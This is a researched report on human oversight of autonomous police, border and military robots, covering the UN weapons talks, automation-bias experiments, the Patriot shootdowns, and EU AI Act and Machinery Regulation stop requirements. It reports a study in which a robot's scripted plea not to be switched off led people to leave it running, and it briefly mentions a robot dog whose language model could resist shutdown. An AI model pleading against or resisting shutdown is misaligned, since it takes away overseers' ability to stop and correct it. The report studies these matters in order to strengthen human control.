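The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. They gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not give a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The agreement creates no new restrictions in the meantime, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

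The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the rest. Russia used this power all week to object to the agenda, prevent formal negotiations and keep out observers, including the European Union (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico and NPR). Delegates got round the veto by talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, Turkey, South Korea and Israel also resisted binding rules. South Korea and Israel make the guns described above and have hostile forces across a border, so their reluctance is unsurprising.

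Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A Brazilian diplomat said several of them softened their position in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. France suggested a document with some binding and some optional parts.

The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted what it called a missed opportunity. It noted that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 countries in support of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98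 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She is right that governments have now agreed to write an instrument, which they had failed to do in more than ten years of talks. But Russia and the United States will still be able to block a binding one in 2028.

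### Why the talks leave most policing out

Even a strong protocol would not apply to the robots that police use at a protest, because the convention covers armed conflict. Its scope clause, as amended in 2001, expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The experts' draft has the same limit, in brackets to show that the wording is still under discussion.

In armed conflict, soldiers may attack people for belonging to a category, such as enemy fighters, but police must justify force against each person. Brehm therefore concludes that the law of war leaves some room for lawful use of autonomous weapons and that human rights law leaves extremely little. She adds that the people using such a weapon must be able to work out in time which law applies.

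If an armed unit attacks a border fence guarded by an autonomous gun, the law of war governs the shooting. An hour later a smuggler or a family may approach the same gun, and the rules for police apply. The autonomous mode that was lawful during the attack would then be unlawful, and someone would have to turn it off, which nobody could do remotely if the attack had cut the communications link.

American rules have a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons, but it binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply even to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive would cover a sentry gun that the US Army put on the Mexican border, but not an identical gun installed by Customs and Border Protection or a city police force.

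A treaty on weapons of war could still influence the police, because manufacturers might stop offering an autonomous mode that no army could lawfully use, and legislators might borrow the treaty's wording. The history of tear gas suggests, though, that a military ban might not carry over to policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on rioters, which is why Haryana's officers could drop it on farmers.

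Governments could avoid the limit by negotiating in the UN General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots had named it as an alternative before the conference, according to Anews. A treaty written there could cover police and border guards from the start. Russia and the United States could not veto the negotiations, but the treaty would not bind them unless they joined it.

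## Experiments on whether people intervene

A person who can veto a drone's use of tear gas, or a soldier who must approve a sentry gun's shot, can prevent a mistake only by noticing it, deciding to act and doing so in time. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly with students, army cadets and online volunteers, so the results may not fully apply to a police officer or border agent in charge of a robot.

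### Following a robot out of a fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people in a simulated fire would follow a robot they had reason to distrust. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a survey. On the way, it took some of them into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

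All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers also tested more obvious failures on smaller groups. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must have been among the 16 people in the smaller trials. In one of those trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

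The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers acknowledged other reasons the volunteers, who were mostly students, might have followed the robot. They might have known they were safe, wanted to be polite or thought that following it was part of the experiment. The last possibility is the most serious weakness, because the volunteers had spent the whole session doing what the researchers asked.

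*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual version by members of the same research group. In some runs one robot led the participant to an exit, and in others several robots stood at junctions and pointed. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
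|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, an earlier mistake alone deterred few people from following it. If the mistake and the crowd had each reduced trust independently, about 36 per cent of those who saw both would still have followed (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.6), but fewer than 12 per cent did. People seem to act on a machine's past failure mainly when they see signs that it is failing again. A police supervisor who sees only the robot's camera feed may never see those signs. However, the participants were in no danger, and Wagner says that physical tests of the group's earlier simulations had mixed results.

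Wagner wants evacuation robots to look authoritative, with flashing lights and forceful gestures, because many people ignore fire alarms. The same features would make people more likely to follow a robot that is wrong, so he would allow such robots only once their developers have shown that the robots do no harm. A police department's badge on a robot also gives it some of that authority.

### A robot that asks to stay on

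Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, gave 85 people, almost all of them students, a chance to switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each person first spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. For half of them, the experimenters had the robot plead to stay on and say that it was scared.

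Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it. Those who switched it off after a plea took an average of ten seconds to try, against 4.7 seconds when the robot was silent. The times after a plea varied so much that a few long hesitations probably raised the average. Still, Spot, at top speed, could walk another 8.5 metres in the extra 5.3 seconds.

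Nobody had told the participants that they ought to switch the robot off, and the robot was doing no harm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would hesitate to stop a robot that was crushing a person. It is more relevant to cases where it is unclear whether the robot should be stopped, such as when a patrol robot blocks someone's way while politely saying it is on police business.

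The trouble people had switching the robot off may matter more for the design of stop controls. Of the 71 who tried, 35 failed at the first attempt, 8 needed between four and seven attempts, and 11 needed help from the experimenter. A short press only produced a status report, and the user had to hold the button down to shut the robot off. The instructor had explained this in passing before the session. An officer who has seen a stop button only in a briefing may have the same trouble.

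### Accepting a machine's identification

A person supervising a recognition system has to decide whether to believe its output. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also been to university.

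Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the advice against a guide, the public sample followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. That figure seems to count trials with correct advice too. If so, people who received wrong advice followed it more than 9 per cent of the time.

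The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5 per cent of trials against 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, apparently because they count differently, but the cadets changed less by either count.) The adviser's record also influenced the cadets more. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training, while the public switched almost as often in one case as the other.

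Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help to explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who can recognise an aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice. If skill at the task explains the difference, training police supervisors to read a crowd would achieve more than a course on how AI works.

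Two features of the experiment probably made people more careful than they would be at work. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a robot's supervisor usually sees the machine's label first. The advice was also often wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore scrutinize a good recognition system less than a mediocre one.

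Researchers cannot easily avoid this problem. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an emergency medicine study, gave 35 clinicians with trauma certification a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The AI had to make enough mistakes for the study to measure over-reliance, but not so many that the clinicians stopped trusting it. The clinicians were much closer to emergency staff than students are, but they were judging treatment advice rather than deciding whether to stop a machine.

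People also reject correct information from machines. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. This is another reason to make it easier for a supervisor to stop a machine from using force than to order it to do so.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode the operator can only veto firing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as having human "override" capabilities.

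*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes how the second shootdown followed an attempt to strengthen human control. After the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until somebody made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The units were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired, and the interceptor shot down the F-18 while searching for the missile.

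The officer had unknowingly switched from having to authorise a launch to having to veto one. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had followed their training and the board was judging with hindsight.

In 2004 a team from the Army Research Laboratory reviewed both incidents, interviewed staff and watched crews train, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The general who requested the review was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says the Army had reduced training after the 1991 Gulf War, drilled crews by rote and taught them to trust the system without question.

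He concludes that people are so bad at monitoring for long periods that they can't reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that such a system is in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained. This is an insider's judgement and not a controlled experiment, but it deserves weight because he warned the Army about these problems in 1992, before any accidents had happened.

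*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. It argues that contractors were too cut off from the soldiers who would use Patriot, and that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the malfunction. The two explanations are compatible, since Hawley himself complains that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to intervene. A police department that buys a robot with the same flaw cannot fix it by giving officers more training.

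### How many robots one person can supervise

Even an alert supervisor can attend to only so many machines. Researchers call this number the fan-out and estimate it as

N = NT / IT + 1

where the neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, IT, is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. The added one is the robot receiving attention. Suppose that each patrol robot can run for four minutes by itself and then needs 40 seconds of help. One person can supervise 240 / 40 + 1, or seven robots. The formula gives the same answer as the one used earlier for drones if the time between requests includes the 40 seconds of help.

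Seven is too many in practice, because the formula assumes that the robots' requests never overlap. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a robot waits about a minute on average for the supervisor, and about two of the seven are out of action at any moment. If a surge in the crowd triggers requests from all seven at once, the last robot waits four minutes. A shared cause like this produced the robotaxi backlog in San Francisco. With four robots, the average wait for random requests falls to about 22 seconds and the longest wait in a surge to two minutes.

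The estimate also counts only the problems that robots report. Patriot, for example, did not prompt anyone to check whether its missile track was real. Supervisors need spare time to look at machines that seem to be working, and a supervisor at the fan-out limit has none.

The largest trials involved far more than seven robots. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023) found that one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but that their workload repeatedly exceeded an overload threshold. Another OFFSET team tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years. Its paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), examines whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

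If each robot needed 40 seconds of help, a supervisor of 100 would have to leave each one alone for 66 minutes at a time. The second OFFSET team avoided this by giving the swarm mission-level objectives. That may be a sensible way to have 30 drones surround a building, but the operator does not check what each drone is about to do. The trials therefore do not support the claim that one officer could approve each use of force by 100 robots.

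*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a smaller trial, in which a team's robots explored underground sites in a DARPA competition that allowed one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or locations, and the team found that quick human intervention could help. His workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until seemingly small changes to the system reduced it again.

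### What might keep supervisors alert

Training has the most evidence behind it, but the results are mixed. The cadets did better than the public, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may not be due to training. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, that those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and that the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A half-day course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them more careful.

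After 2003, the Army added training scenarios like the two shootdowns and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happen in operational tests, particularly when events depart from the script. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from an aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

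Drills with surprise failures are meant to prepare people for unexpected events. Two studies provide indirect evidence about them, though neither tested drills. Lyell and Coiera found that people check more when a machine's accuracy varies, which supports using such drills. The fire experiment suggests the opposite, because a failure minutes earlier made no difference. However, one strange detour on the way to a meeting room may teach people less than repeated failures in the task itself.

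Airport security software adds pictures of fictitious weapons to the X-ray images of some bags. A police system could likewise slip false proposals into a supervisor's queue and block any that he accepts from reaching a robot. If he reviews 300 proposals a shift for 20 shifts a month, and the system makes one real mistake in that month, he has to find one error in 6,000. With three planted errors per shift, about one proposal in 100 would be wrong, and the department could measure how many of the planted errors he catches.

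The argument for limiting the number of robots per operator is based on the workload trials, in which operators' strain rose with the size of the fleet. The trials did not establish a safe number for police work, so a department would have to find its own using the kind of surge test proposed earlier for drones.

A separate safety officer could give the second warning that changed people's minds in the virtual evacuation. But a second person who relies on the same screen may make the same mistake, as the technician did when the Nogales pilot's aircraft lost engine power. The arrangement described earlier for Spot, in which one officer drives and another holds the stop control, therefore works best if the second officer can see the scene directly. The Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions after 2003, but it also changed the training, so its experience cannot show how much an extra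 person helps.

If a system requires a reason only when the supervisor refuses a proposal, accepting becomes the easy choice. Requiring a reason either way would remove that bias. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the machine's output independently. That finding supports requiring a reason for both choices but is not a test of it, and a tired supervisor could still click the first reason on a menu. It would probably work better to have the supervisor record what he sees before seeing the machine's proposal, as participants did in the aircraft experiment.

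Either method takes time, and an extra ten seconds per request would cut the fan-out in the example from seven robots to five. That reduction is reasonable when the requests are for permission to use force. Someone pressing an emergency stop should never have to give a reason first, but the department can ask for one afterwards.

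## What European Union law requires and whom it exempts

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), names automation bias and requires designers to account for it. This duty applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, which excludes many police robots, and it has not yet taken effect.

### What Article 14 lets a supervisor do

Article 14 of the Act binds the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to:

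- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

The right to disregard an output is enough when a system only gives advice. If the system matches a woman to a wanted list, an agent can check her papers and let her pass. But if a robot is already pushing her against a wall, the agent needs to be able to stop it.

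Article 14 does not expressly require a person to authorise a machine's actions in advance. A machine that acts unless somebody stops it could comply, although a regulator might argue that a veto is too weak where the machine can use force, because oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks". The provider's duty to supply the listed abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no response time, unlike California's rule for robotaxi hotlines, and does not define a safe state, which is hard to define for a drone or a walking robot.

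The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force or border agency. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

This division of duties affects who is responsible after an accident. If the stop button failed, the provider has probably broken its duty. If the button worked but the officer holding it was untrained, or had to ask a superior before pressing it, the deployer probably has. Responsibility is less clear if one officer was watching 40 robots. The provider should have explained how much attention each robot needs, and the police force should have made sure the officer had time to give it, but neither article limits the number of robots per person.

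### Three machines under the Act

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second applies to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including some in policing and border control. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them.

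| | Patrol robot that identifies nobody | Border robot that identifies people | Drone carrying tear gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under Annex I? | Possibly, but not if its maker designed it specially for police | Possibly, with the same exception | Probably not |
| High-risk under Annex III? | No, unless it profiles people or assesses their risk of offending | Yes, in most cases | No, unless it identifies or profiles people |
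| Military or national-security exclusion? | Not in ordinary policing | Only if that is its sole purpose | Not in ordinary policing |
| Does Article 14 apply directly? | No | Yes, to the identification software | Probably not |

Annex III's entries on law enforcement cover lie detectors, tools that weigh evidence, profiling, and assessments of who may commit a crime or fall victim to one. They do not cover moving through a crowd or blocking a street, so a robot that only patrols and streams video is not on the list. A robot that picks out "suspicious" people might be, depending on how its software does so.

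A software update that added facial recognition would put the patrol robot on the list. Much of the robot's use of that feature would also be illegal, because Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The patrol robot could also enter the high-risk class through *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It requires special assessment of machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. Software that learns to avoid pedestrians might qualify, though a manufacturer could argue that a model no longer evolves if it stops learning before sale.

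Even if the software qualifies, Article 14 will not apply to it directly, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should not normally need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP.

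Requiring only one set of paperwork is a reasonable aim, but the Omnibus leaves Article 26 off the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. A police force whose robot was high-risk only as machinery would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to supervise it.

Annex III lists remote biometric identification, which includes picking a face out of a crowd, and separately lists systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control, except those that check travel documents. A surveillance tower like those on the US border, which classifies a moving shape as a person without identifying them, would probably fall into the second category if an EU country installed it. Its provider could still avoid the high-risk duties by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task, but would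 have to document that assessment and register the system.

The high-risk system in this robot is the software that identifies people, which may be separate from the software that makes it walk. A stop button that ended the face matching but left the robot walking could arguably satisfy Article 14. A border agency should therefore ask for a way to stop both the face matching and the walking.

An agency cannot avoid the Act by calling the border a security matter, because border control is one of the Act's categories. The Act's exclusion for defence would cover an army robot that watched only for an invading force. If the robot also watched for migrants, the Act would apply, because the robot would not be used "exclusively" for defence.

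Annex III of the AI Act has no entry for using force, such as firing tear gas from a drone. Annex I includes civil aviation law, but that law does not normally apply to aircraft while they do police work for a member state. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, aircraft and machinery designed specially for police. It covers ordinary machinery mounted on an aircraft, but the drone's gas launcher would probably be excluded as a weapon or as police equipment.

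A drone that decided by itself when to gas a crowd would probably fall within the AI Act but outside its high-risk class. Neither the Act nor the Machinery Regulation would require a way to stop it. Human rights law would still limit the force that police could use. A government could try to claim the national-security exclusion during a riot, but it would gain little, because the Act would impose few requirements on the drone.

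The Commission can fill this gap without a new law. Article 7 lets it add a use to Annex III if the use falls in a field already listed there, such as law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the existing uses. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The guidelines could settle borderline cases, such as the robot that flags suspicious people, but they cannot add uses to the annex.

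### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a robot at a crossing matches a traveller's face to a wanted person's, the agent beside it and a colleague must each check the match before detaining the traveller on that basis. The rule does not cover a tower that only detects people, or a passport gate that compares a traveller with his own photograph.

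The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. An agency therefore needs a basis in law for an exemption and cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff.

The Act's preamble justifies the exception by the "specificities" of these fields but does not list them. The reasons are probably practical. An officer may be patrolling alone, a suspect may walk away while the officer looks for a colleague, and a busy crossing may have to process thousands of travellers a day.

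Critics object that the exception applies where a false match does the most harm. Police can arrest a person they misidentify and border guards can turn him back, whereas a shop can ask him to leave. ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of rights groups, complained in 2024 that the Act created a separate, weaker set of rules for police and migration authorities.

The workload argument is weak at a staffed crossing. Suppose a system scans 5,000 people a day and wrongly matches one in a thousand. If two agents each spend a minute on each of the five false matches, the checks take ten minutes of staff time a day. If each agent wrongly confirms one false match in ten, a single agent would stop about 180 innocent people a year, while two judging independently would stop about 18. These figures are illustrative, and the benefit shrinks if the second agent sees the first one's answer before answering.

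The argument is stronger for an officer patrolling alone at night. But the second person could check the images from a control room, so a national law that waived the rule for every patrol would be hard to justify.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, under rules that closely follow ISO's. But its general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stops, do not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". On a robot with an arm, the required emergency stop would therefore have to halt the arm but not necessarily the legs or wheels.

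Separate rules cover travel. A driver must be able to slow and stop the machine, with an independent backup where safety requires one. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

- The driver loses control.
- The machine receives a stop signal.
- It detects a fault in a safety-related part.
- It receives no validation signal within a specified time.

The validation signal is a heartbeat signal. The regulation sets no maximum for the "specified time", so a buyer still has to ask how long it is.

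An autonomous mobile machine must either stay inside a protected enclosure or carry sensors that detect people, animals and other obstacles, so a robot that patrols a street needs sensors. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also have a supervisory function that sends information and warnings to a remote person. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

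These rules are more concrete than Article 14. One of them lets the supervisor use the remote controls only when he can see the machine's surroundings, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. That makes sense for starting a robot, but read literally, the rule also blocks a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. Designers can avoid the problem by making the robot stop by itself when it loses the camera feed.

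Two less prominent rules address failures described earlier. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, which would rule out a robot dog whose language model could resist its own shutdown. Designers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress, in part by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is the kind of monitoring Patriot crews do.

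The regulation also requires autonomous machines with software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. National authorities can use the record to check that the machine complies. The rule limits the record to that purpose, so it gives people injured by a robot no right to see the data.

None of this applies to machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The exemption depends on what the maker designed the machine for, not who bought it. Spot is sold mainly for industrial sites, so it should remain covered when a police force buys one. A robot dog designed to fire nets for the police would be exempt. The exclusion does not mention borders, so the status of a machine designed for border guards is less clear. It would probably be exempt if the guards are police officers, but might not be if they are civilian customs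 staff.

Governments have a reason to set their own specifications for such equipment. Rioters could, for example, stop an armoured vehicle that had an emergency stop button on the outside. But the exclusion also treats a patrol robot among shoppers differently from a delivery robot of the same weight and speed, although the two pose much the same danger.

### When the duties start

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

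| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans, including most live facial recognition by police in public, and its duty on AI literacy |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including Articles 14 and 26 and the two-person rule |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products; the Commission's AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
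| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national regulators were not in place on time. The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in AI regulation, but the Omnibus comes close to pausing the regulation of human oversight for police and border robots.

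Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A company that sold its first border robot in November 2027 could supply identical ones, without the stop that Article 14 requires, until August 2030. That deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities, so a private security firm could go on using an older model indefinitely.

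### What a buyer is owed today

The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027. It entitles a police force that buys a general-purpose robot to a machine with a CE mark, a declaration of conformity, instructions and the required stopping devices. The directive already requires a remote-controlled machine to stop when it loses its validation signal, but only the new regulation requires a supervisory function for autonomous machines.

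A force that buys a robot designed specially for police is not entitled to any of this. The directive's *Article 1 Scope* contains the same police and military exclusion as the regulation that will replace it.

The AI Act currently adds little for either buyer. Its bans apply, and so does its duty on AI literacy, which falls on the police force as well as the provider. The Omnibus weakened that duty, so the force and the provider must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course might be enough to comply, even if it did nothing to reduce automation bias.

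A police force that wants a working stop on a specially designed robot therefore has to require one in the purchase contract. The contract should state how quickly the robot must stop, what state it must end up in, and what it must do if the radio link fails.
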